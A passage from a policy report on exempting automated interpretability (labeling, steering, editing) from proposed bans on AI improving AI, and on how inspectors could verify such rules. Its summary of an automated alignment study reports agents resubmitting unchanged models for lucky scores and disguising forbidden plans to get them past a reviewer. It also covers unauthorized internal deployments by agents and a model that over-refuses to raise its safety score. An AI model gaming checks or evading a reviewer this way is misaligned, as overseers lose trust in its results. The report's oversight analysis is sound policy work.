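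Both exceptions depend on how little the AI contributes, not on the purpose of the work, and the plan's published summary has no exception for safety research. starship006 doubts that anyone could apply such a limit. Many programmers let an AI tool draft a function that they could have written more slowly themselves, then edit it. It is unclear how much time the tool has to save before its contribution is "major".

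In an online discussion, one of the plan's writers replied that the rule covers only "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimization rather than by human programmers. A reader pointed out that this definition includes ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system, because training is a form of optimization. The definition also includes every explainer model in the earlier sections. It might include a sparse autoencoder, whose features are learned in training, but not a short program that finds a steering vector by subtracting averages, though there is no obvious reason for a ban to treat the two differently.

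The draft treaty published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restricts research whether humans or AIs do it. Its Article VIII covers improvements to the methods used to create the most advanced ("frontier") models, if those improvements would "improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". It also covers training methods for consumer hardware, approaches to AI beyond machine learning, and better AI chips.

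A division of a new international agency would classify all restricted research as Controlled or Banned. Countries would have to monitor Controlled Research, open it to the agency's review, and prevent Banned Research. The division could also answer researchers' questions about the boundary and change it later. The article doesn't mention interpretability or list any permitted research.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related agreement with narrower wording. Its Article VIII restricts only research that would "materially advance" toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. A better training method counts if it would "significantly" raise capabilities toward that level or "dramatically" reduce the computing power needed. The article permits and encourages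 research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modeling, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

Neither this article nor the notes on it mention interpretability. Elsewhere in the paper, Scher and colleagues say that researchers can sometimes "identify and activate features" in a model, but they mention this only to show how little anyone understands about what goes on inside. They add that nobody can adjust a model's weights by hand to give it a particular goal.

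The notes are also broader than the article. They extend the ban to any research that "might" make training more efficient or models more capable, including work on algorithms for inference (running a trained model). "Might" is a much lower threshold than "significantly". Steering is an inference technique, so an official who relied on the notes could restrict steering research that the article seems to allow.

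### Labels, vectors and edits under each wording

The table applies the three wordings to work done by an AI system. This application is an interpretation, because none of the wording above mentions these operations.

| | Labeling | Steering | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Unclear: depends on whether the labels play a major role in improving a model | Covered if the AI has a major role in using it to improve a model | Covered if the AI has a major role in using it to improve a model |
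| If Anyone Builds It | Probably not restricted | Unclear, especially if it makes a model cheaper to use | New methods may be restricted; using an old one probably isn't |
| Scher and colleagues | Probably not restricted, but not on the permitted list | Probably not restricted by the article; perhaps by the notes | Probably not restricted by the article; new methods perhaps by the notes |

Whether the ban in *A Narrow Path* covers an AI's interpretability work depends largely on whether that work is later used to improve a model. When GPT-4 labeled neurons in GPT-2 XL, it didn't improve any model. The verbalizer that led Anthropic's researchers to the faulty training data behind Claude's stray Russian replies only wrote text, but it arguably had a major role in an improvement, though one could also call that role minor because people found the bad examples. A brief steering run to check a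 label improves nothing and would presumably be legal. The ban therefore doesn't separate reading from intervention, and it would let a person steer or edit a model for any purpose.

The treaty's efficiency clause is hardest to apply to steering. Suppose a company puts a 300-token instruction in front of every request, and the request and answer together average 700 tokens. If a steering vector had the same effect as the instruction, the model would process 700 tokens instead of 1,000, or 30 percent fewer. That would make AI "use" more efficient in the ordinary sense of the word.

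But the treaty restricts only improvements to the methods that create frontier models, and this vector is added to a finished one. The words "deployment, or use" don't settle whether the clause also covers changes made after training. A prosecutor might argue that those words would be pointless if the clause stopped at training, but a new training method can also produce a model that is cheaper to run. The treaty would more clearly apply to the vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained to improve mathematical reasoning. If a company used that technique to finish its frontier models, the technique would be part of how the company created them.

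The treaty and the agreement by Scher and colleagues both restrict research into methods, which is different from restricting their use. An AI system that used ROME to correct facts in a product's model would be changing the model but not obviously doing research. *A Narrow Path* would forbid this if the corrections amounted to an improvement. So adding the same exemption for automated interpretability to each text would create exceptions to quite different prohibitions.

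Scher and colleagues also limit training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Their agreement would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². These limits would hardly affect interpretability. For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training a natural language autoencoder took a day and a half, or about 130,000 seconds, on 16 H100 chips. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training, so the run used at most

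16 × 10¹⁵ × 130,000 ≈ 2 × 10²¹ FLOP

which is a fifth of the level at which monitoring would begin. Sixteen H100s is also the largest concentration of chips that the agreement would allow outside monitored facilities.

Some other proposals would rarely affect feature labeling, steering or model editing. For example, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a consensus statement from Beijing that no AI system should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". This wouldn't apply to a model that edits a different model, and it would allow a model to improve itself if a person approved.

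In the United States, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw certain systems instead of certain research. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* reports that these include systems that surpass human intelligence and systems with dangerous abilities such as "subverting shutdown commands". Labeling the features of such a system would not change its legal status, but an edit that enabled a model to subvert shutdown commands might make the model illegal. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that a British proposal also targets superintelligent systems, which its sponsor described in Parliament as capable of improving themselves.

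### Why safety researchers want the help of AI

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists labeling neurons among the safety work that AI systems already do, along with checking models' written reasoning for signs of cheating and evaluating their outputs during training. These evaluations differ from labeling because they can affect how the model's weights change. An exemption for everything on the list would therefore let AI systems take part in training other models.

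He argues that safety researchers should use AI to keep pace with capabilities research. If AI systems accelerate capabilities research while people do safety research without them, developers will probably end up with systems they can't control. Renouncing AI help now would mean giving up "the most powerful tool in the toolbox", which he also calls the most dangerous.

This argument is somewhat weaker under an effective ban, because capabilities researchers would lose the help of AI too. But Carlsmith also hopes for a period when AI systems can help greatly with safety and cannot yet overpower humanity, and he thinks the time gained by pausing then would be especially valuable. A ban without an exemption would provide that time but prevent AI systems from using it for safety research. He acknowledges that systems this capable could also drive rapid progress in capabilities if someone used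 them for that.

Scher and colleagues are much less hopeful about automating research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The first systems that can do this research may not be able to solve the hard problems, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Developers may also be unable to trust or control them. Scher and colleagues therefore call it "an irresponsible gamble" to rely on this plan.

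That is a good reason not to plan on AI solving alignment by itself, but a weak objection to labeling, where a fairly ordinary model writes short descriptions that people can test. Their agreement would also need interpretability, or something like it, to succeed. One possible condition they give for lifting the restrictions is that the alignment field has a record of solving problems over several years. It is hard to imagine such a field without ways of looking inside models, and a single SAE has far too many features for people to label by hand. An interviewee in the study by Field and colleagues said that a major milestone toward automated AI research would be losing the ability to understand how models work at all.

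The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would let existing models keep running. In August 2025 they judged that these models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence by doing research. That judgment is already old. In a more recent statement, which Jack Clark reprints in his newsletter, signatories including the chief executive of Anthropic say the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They ask for tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, which is much less than a ban. As such automation gets closer, AI systems become more useful for interpretability, but an exemption for that work could also allow more of the research a ban is meant to stop.

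### Why exceptions could weaken a ban

An exemption would give companies a reason to describe other work as interpretability. starship006 expects AI developers to resist a ban on AIs improving AIs as strongly as they can, because it would interfere with their main business. A company searching for steering vectors that raise a benchmark score could describe the search as a large test of feature labels, since both involve running thousands of short interventions and recording what changed.

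Even a few missed discoveries could matter a lot. *Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that a single 2017 paper started the current wave of language models by making them practical to train on specialized chips. If another discovery made powerful AI trainable on ordinary computers, a ban would have to become much more intrusive and would fail sooner.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, the computing power needed would fall by a factor of 3⁵ = 243. A result that now takes just over 10²⁴ FLOP, which is prohibited, would then take about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, too little to require approval or monitoring. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, by itself reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2.

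They are especially worried about discoveries that make much better use of inference or fine-tuning. This is a stronger argument against exempting research on steering and editing than against exempting labels. Research on steering aims to get more from a model at inference, and Sinii and colleagues' vectors are close to a form of fine-tuning. A million labels are less likely to contain such a discovery, though the work on induction heads helped researchers design H3.

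AI researchers disagree about whether firm prohibitions are sensible. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the interviewees split over "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if crossed.

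An interviewee who works on forecasting described what Field and colleagues call the specification problem: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent. An exemption has the same problem. Letting the AI write text but not change a model is a concrete rule, but the text may help someone build a more capable model. An exemption only for interpretability that doesn't advance capabilities is closer to the real concern, but when the AI writes a label, nobody can know whether that label will advance them.

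Other interviewees said that a red line would hold back useful work if drawn too early and be useless if drawn too late. Some thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. A former researcher at a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". If that is right, a crude exemption with a few predictable mistakes might be better than a subtle one that depends on officials' judgment.

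Almost all the interviewees favored transparency, such as a duty to report progress in automating AI research, and five clearly preferred it to fixed limits. The treaty's category of Controlled Research would allow something similar within a ban. An agency could permit AI systems to run steering tests, for example, on condition that the laboratory opened the work to review. (How an agency would verify this is a separate difficulty.)

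The study is better evidence of what the interviewees argued than of how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who agreed were not a random sample. They also used Claude to classify the interviewees' positions from the transcripts. The questions were about automated AI research in general, so the answers don't show how many of the researchers would accept an exemption for labeling.

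### A European rule based on computing power

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act already set a threshold for when changing a model has legal consequences. A company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model, with its own legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances.

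Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives fallback thresholds for when the company can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original model took to train. They are a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk, the most capable class, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

A small edit comes nowhere near either figure. Take a model with 8 billion weights, and suppose an editor searches for the new value in 100 steps, processing 1,000 tokens at each. Training calculations take roughly six operations per weight per token, so the edit costs about

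6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 100 × 1,000 = 4.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

Reaching the lower threshold of 3.3 × 10²² would take about seven million such edits. Making 10,000 edits, as many facts as MEMIT inserted into GPT-J, would use less than a five-hundredth of that. Building a steering vector from a few thousand short texts takes a similar amount of compute, and adding it takes only a few thousand additions per token.

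According to its FAQ, the Commission would begin enforcing the duties of general-purpose model providers, including through fines, on August 2, 2026. The guidelines are not legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission says it will have to assess each case individually.

The Commission uses computing power as a proxy for whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold. That suits a rule meant to spare small companies paperwork, but computing power is a poor proxy for a modification's effect on safety. Li and Kasneci's steering vectors, for example, made Llama much less safe under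 attack while using negligible computing power.

The rule also exempts the companies that a ban on AI improving AI would most need to cover. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the threshold applies only to downstream companies, which build on another company's model. When the original developer further trains or fine-tunes its own model, the result is never a new model under the guidelines. This suits the AI Act because the developer already has a provider's duties. But if a ban borrowed this definition of a modified model, a developer could have its AI systems retrain its own models without limit.

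## Where an exemption could draw the line

An exemption for automated interpretability has to define what an AI system may do to another model. Lawmakers could draw the line based on the operation the system performs, how long the change lasts, where the changed model goes, or whether the model improves. None of the proposals in the previous section sets out these options, so the comparison below is this report's own analysis.

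### Four tests and six cases

Suppose the law lets an AI system work on another model as long as one condition holds. There are four candidates:

- Operation: the AI system doesn't intervene at all, so the model's activations and weights stay exactly as they would have been.
- Persistence: no change to the model outlasts the experiment.
- Destination: nobody deploys the changed model or uses it to build another.
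- Effect: the model shows no measured gain in capability.

The table applies each condition to six cases, with an AI system doing the work every time. (Ablating a feature means holding its activation at zero.)

| Case | Operation | Persistence | Destination | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling a million features of a frozen model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ablating a feature to score a label | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
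| Steering a model during an audit | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Normally allowed |
| Running a deployed service with a constant steering vector | Forbidden | Forbidden, if repeated use counts as a lasting change | Forbidden | Depends on the vector |
| Correcting a fact in the weights | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless someone discards the edited copy | Allowed only if the edited model stays in the laboratory | Probably allowed for one fact |
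| Turning an edited explanation into a steering vector | Making the vector allowed, adding it forbidden | Allowed in a short trial | Allowed until the vector goes into a product | Depends on the vector |

All four tests permit labeling, at least when the explainer is a model that already exists. Training a new explainer is harder to classify because the explainer itself gets better.

The operation test is the simplest to state. It would stop an AI system from ablating one feature for a few tokens to check a label, even though this does no lasting harm. It would also permit nearly all the preparation for steering. An AI system could turn an edited explanation into a steering vector without touching the model under study, then give the vector to a person, who would only have to add it to the model's activations.

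The persistence test would let an AI system check its labels and help with audits, but much would depend on what counts as an experiment. Each addition of a steering vector lasts for one run, so a company could describe a commercial service as millions of very short experiments. Golden Gate Claude was a brief research demonstration, but it was open to the public. The test would also permit a search through thousands of brief interventions for the one that most improves a benchmark score, since the model returns to normal after each trial. It would forbid some useful research, because auditors need to keep altered models to practice on, such as the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a concealed goal.

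The destination test would let a laboratory keep such models. It would also let an AI system edit facts, weaken a research model's safeguards or raise its abilities, as long as the result was not deployed. That risk is reasonable with a small model that only answers test questions, but much worse with a capable model that works as an agent inside the company, so "deploy" would have to include internal use. Most of the useful work that the test forbids is repair. An AI system could find a wrong answer in a product and work out the edit that fixes it, but the company could not ship the edited model.

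The effect test comes closest to the purpose of a ban on AI improving AI. It would allow a vector that makes a service more formal and forbid vectors like those of Sinii and colleagues, which made models better at mathematics. But it would not cover Li and Kasneci's unrepaired vectors, which made models less safe under attack, because it applies only to capability gains. The test can also forbid safety work, since a model that stops inventing facts is safer but will probably score higher too. Nobody can apply the test until the AI system has made the change and someone has measured the result.

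### What permitting only reading would cost

If the exemption covered only reading a model's internals, AI systems could no longer test labels that describe a feature's effects or suppress suspicious features for an auditor. People could still do both, but at a much smaller scale.

A ban with this exemption would also stop AI systems from doing safety work that consists of changing models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) measured how well AI systems can do such work on ten kinds of misbehavior, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

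For each kind, five research agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up, and trained a small open model with 2 to 7 billion weights for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result for the other agents to see. The agents were not allowed to train on benchmark data, or on answers from Claude or any larger model.

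The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The overall score was the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks. Suppose a method raises one benchmark from 0.5 to 0.8, closing 0.6 of the gap, and another from 0.6 to 0.7, closing 0.25. Its overall score is √(0.6 × 0.25) ≈ 0.39. If either benchmark hadn't improved, the overall score would have been zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving one benchmark and ignoring the rest. This precaution was necessary because when agents optimized a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model processes), their method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2 percent on a related one, and did worse than the untrained model on another.

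In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the kind of misbehavior. In all ten cases, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, since the people could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

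In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model that had not yet gone through most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. A ban on AI improving AI would forbid this work, since Sonnet 5 was improving a more capable model from its own developer. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already described another agent that reduces sycophancy and political bias by fine-tuning models.

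An exemption for reading, steering and editing would still have excluded most of this work, because most of it is ordinary training. Of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed, 56 percent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and 28 percent on preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Only 24 percent used steering, and those methods combined it with training.

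Steering mattered most for sycophancy, where it appeared in 74 percent of the methods in the main run. The agent typically steered a copy of the model away from sycophancy and trained the original to imitate it. The best of these methods scored 26.4 percent. In another run, the researchers ruled out steering, preference optimization, reinforcement learning and weight merging, and the best score was 18.7 percent.

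That 7.7-point difference is weak evidence about the value of steering, because the agents lost several other tools at the same time and each score comes from one run. In a companion experiment on the same problem, repeated runs under identical conditions differed by more than the six-to-nine-point gaps the researchers were trying to explain.

The persistence test can miss steering that has a lasting effect. An AI system could steer the copy, collect its answers and switch the steering off, and a person could then train another model on the answers. The effect of the steering would remain in the new model's weights. The destination test covers this case because somebody has used a changed model to build another.

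Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour in Claude usage fees, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents running for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips, while 240 hours of researchers' time would cost $36,000. An hour of an agent's work may be worth less than an hour of a researcher's, but the price difference is large enough that a laboratory forced to rely on people would try far fewer methods.

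Letting agents do this work under human direction could reduce the loss. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a person's idea with 30 that started from the agents' own ideas, and found similar results. A legal duty to start from a human idea would therefore have had little effect on the results. It would probably not have restrained the agents much either, since the instructions let them abandon the idea once they had given it a fair try.

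The study is a limited guide to how much an exemption should give up to keep such work, because all ten of its problems had public benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research is hard to supervise, so automated work could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then trust a model they had failed to align.

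A model's safety score can also rise because the model refuses too many harmless requests. When agents worked on all ten safety dimensions of a 32-billion-parameter model at once, the researchers rejected the highest-scoring version for this reason. It scored 48, while the best acceptable version scored 22.

### What an inspector could check

A test is of limited use if nobody can tell whether a laboratory has passed it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogs 28 mechanisms that could help governments check compliance with limits on AI research, ranging from whistleblower rewards and search warrants to software that monitors chips. Twelve apply to organizations that have declared their work to inspectors, as a laboratory using an exemption would presumably have to do. Scher doesn't say which research a law should restrict, so the mechanisms have to be matched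 to the four tests.

Pre-registration means filing a research plan before the work starts. For an experiment on feature labels, the plan could name the model, the intervention, the scoring rule and what will happen to the altered copy. An inspector could check that plan against the operation, persistence and destination tests in a few minutes. Pre-registration suits the effect test poorly because it is hard to predict what research will lead to. Scher expects pre-registration mainly to prevent accidental violations, but it would also make deliberate ones harder to excuse. If a laboratory broke the rules and no plan had been misclassified, it must have bypassed registration, which is a clear violation.

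In AI-assisted code review, an AI system reads all of a laboratory's code and reports only apparent violations, so that inspectors don't see trade secrets. Chen and colleagues built a small version of this. Their agents had to finalize the written description of each method before seeing any results. A monitor read the code, and a further check compared it with the description. Approval applied only to that exact code, and the scoring program would not run anything else.

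This arrangement didn't stop the agents from trying to cheat. A separate review of the agents' full transcripts flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance. In eight, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan so the reviewer would approve it. None of the eight reached the top three on its leaderboard.

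That is encouraging, but 39 is only the number the monitor caught. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.8's attempts still tend to show up in its written reasoning, and that this may not be true of later models. The reviewer was also Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) advises developers not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. Scher points out that because the laboratory runs the computers, an outside inspector would also need a way to confirm that the review takes place every time.

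Recordkeeping is less intrusive. The laboratory keeps its code changes, meeting notes and logs of computer use, and hands over a selection on request. Scher suggests comparing the records with things an inspector can verify independently, such as product releases.

This suits the destination test well. If the laboratory also kept a cryptographic fingerprint of everything the service loads for each model, an inspector could check whether the model on sale was the one in the records. A fingerprint of the weights alone would miss a steering vector stored in a separate file.

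An inspector could apply the effect test by measuring a model's abilities before and after the work. Scher also lists this mechanism, but warns that the results can justify only further investigation, partly because models increasingly recognize tests. Small changes are also a problem for this test.

Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities, meaning that the 95 percent confidence interval for its new score lay entirely below the interval for the old one. Two of their three ability tests had 200 questions. At a score near 70 percent, each interval extends

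1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.064

or about 6.4 points, on either side. The two intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by nearly 13 points. Chen and colleagues say that their check misses drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points, and the methods they report for five of the ten problems lowered scores on instruction-following by 9.5 to 12 points.

A regulator who looked for gains in the same way would miss gains of that size. Five successive changes could each add five points, 25 in total, and the regulator would detect none of them by comparing each version with the one before. Comparing every version with the original would solve that problem. But to detect a one-point gain by this rule, the regulator would need about 32,000 questions, more than twice the 14,042 in the full MMLU test set. Asking both versions the same questions and comparing their answers one by one would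 take fewer questions, but the measurement would still be too coarse for most single edits.

### Telling reading from steering

The operation test depends on telling reading from steering, which is very hard to do from outside the laboratory. Both require a copy of the weights and a program that exposes the hidden states while the model runs, and the code that records a hidden state can differ by one line from the code that changes it.

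Reading a feature and steering with it take almost the same computing power. A model with 8 billion weights does about 16 billion operations to process a token. If its hidden state has 4,096 numbers, as in Llama 3.1 8B, reading a feature takes 4,096 multiplications and 4,095 additions. Adding a steering vector that someone has already scaled takes 4,096 additions. Steering takes slightly less computation than reading, and both add less than a millionth to the work of running the model.

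Scher considers classifying what chips are doing from signs such as power draw and memory use, but expects most realistic research restrictions to be difficult to enforce this way. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, which would let them run existing models but not train new ones on a large scale. Neither idea would separate reading from steering, because the chips are running a model in both cases.

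A more promising idea from the same agreement is to have inspectors rerun a laboratory's declared work. If the laboratory says it only read a model, an inspector can put the same texts through the same weights and compare the activations with the laboratory's log. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, an accurate log of what the later layers received would contain (3, 1) for a reading run and (4.2, 2.6) for a steering run. The inspector would need the weights, the texts and the log, and would have to allow for small numerical differences between chips. A laboratory could still evade this check by not declaring its steering runs.

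Undeclared work is the hardest to find. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

The automated research on alignment also needed little computing power for training. An H200 does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so even if the agents had trained a model for 30 minutes with every one of the 1,601 methods, the training would have used at most

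1,601 × 1,800 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP

That total is less than a third of the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring a single training run, though it excludes the computing power needed to run Claude.

### An exemption in two parts

One solution is to exempt reading outright and allow interventions under conditions. An AI system could record and describe the internals of any model. It could also ablate, clamp or steer a feature, but only on a copy, only to test a description or carry out an audit, and only under a plan the laboratory had already filed. Editing weights and steering a product would remain banned.

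Exempting labeling, allowing steering under conditions and banning editing would concentrate supervision where an AI system can alter the model or its behavior. Labeling a million features doesn't change the model, and requiring a plan for each label would overwhelm inspectors with paperwork. Interventions are fewer and carry more risk. The conditions on steering would still allow the experiments that interpretability most needs, and the ban on editing would hold the field back relatively little, since a successful edit is such weak evidence of where a model stores a fact.

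The filed plan deals with a problem that none of the four tests solves alone. A laboratory testing labels and one searching for a better model may both run thousands of short interventions, but they score them by different rules. If the filed plan is to have a judge try to match each label to the steered text, the laboratory may not rank the same interventions by their scores in mathematics. The frozen descriptions in the study by Chen and colleagues show that agents can work under such a requirement.

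Inspectors would miss some violations, but a rule can influence people who are never inspected. Scher describes established AI companies as generally law-abiding and guesses, while calling the figure speculative, that making research on frontier AI illegal would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. An engineer can also easily recognize a breach of the rule "no AI system may steer the product", and Scher counts whistleblowers among the most useful ways to find secret projects.

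The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* already has a category for research that may continue under monitoring. Article IX would also allow auditors to work inside selected organizations, including those with projects "difficult to distinguish from Restricted Research". A laboratory that ran steering experiments under an exemption would be an obvious candidate for such auditing.

This exemption would greatly restrict the use of AI systems to repair models. Chen and colleagues' agents could have looked for a sycophancy feature and tested it, but they couldn't have trained even a 2-billion-weight model to be less sycophantic. The exemption would also leave the preparatory work for steering unsupervised, because it counts making a vector from labeled hidden states or from an edited explanation as reading.

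### One rule based on use

The alternative is to apply the destination test to every operation. An AI system could read, steer, edit or fine-tune models in the laboratory, but nobody could deploy a model that an AI system had changed or use that model to build another.

The main argument for this rule is that reading and steering are closely connected. The same direction can serve for both, the same agent can do both with the tools it has, and the only difference may be whether the agent adds the direction to the model's activations, which an inspector can't see. Deployment is easier to observe. Testing labels for a few thousand features takes tens of thousands of steered texts, while a company releases only a few models a year, so an inspector with limited time could examine every release but not every experiment.

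A rule based on use would also give companies less reason to argue over what a technique is called. If the law treats steering, editing and fine-tuning differently, a company can often get the same result with whichever method is legal. Under the destination test, the company may not deploy the changed model, whichever of the three methods produced it.

Safety research would gain a good deal, because agents could try hundreds of training methods on small models, as in the August study, and people could decide which deserved further work. Chen and colleagues have a similar division of labor in mind, in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

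But people can use a method outside the laboratory without using the model. Each agent wrote a full description of what it had done, and the researchers showed that the selected methods also worked on larger models. A company could delete the agent's model, have an engineer follow the description, and deploy a product whose weights no AI system had modified. That may be acceptable when the method reduces sycophancy. But a company could do the same with a method that makes a model better at AI research, and a law that allowed this would fail to cover much of the work in which AI improves AI. Extending the rule to methods would prevent this, but it would also stop people from using the safety methods that the rule was supposed to make possible.

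Internal use is the other weak point. Clymer and colleagues warn that AI agents might set up unauthorized deployments on their own developer's computers, and recommend tools that detect agents misusing large amounts of computing power. Such tools could easily miss a steered or edited model, which needs no more power than the original. Requiring a person to approve a changed model before it goes into service is not enough either, because Clymer and colleagues observe that nobody has settled what meaningful approval would involve.

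The choice between the two designs depends largely on which danger lawmakers want to prevent. If they are mainly worried about altered models reaching users, a rule based on use addresses this directly and gives safety researchers more freedom. If they are worried that AI systems will discover how to build more capable ones, they need to restrict the search itself, and the two-part exemption restricts it more. It would stop an AI system from trying out 10,000 steering vectors to find the best one, even if every trial used a copy kept in-house.
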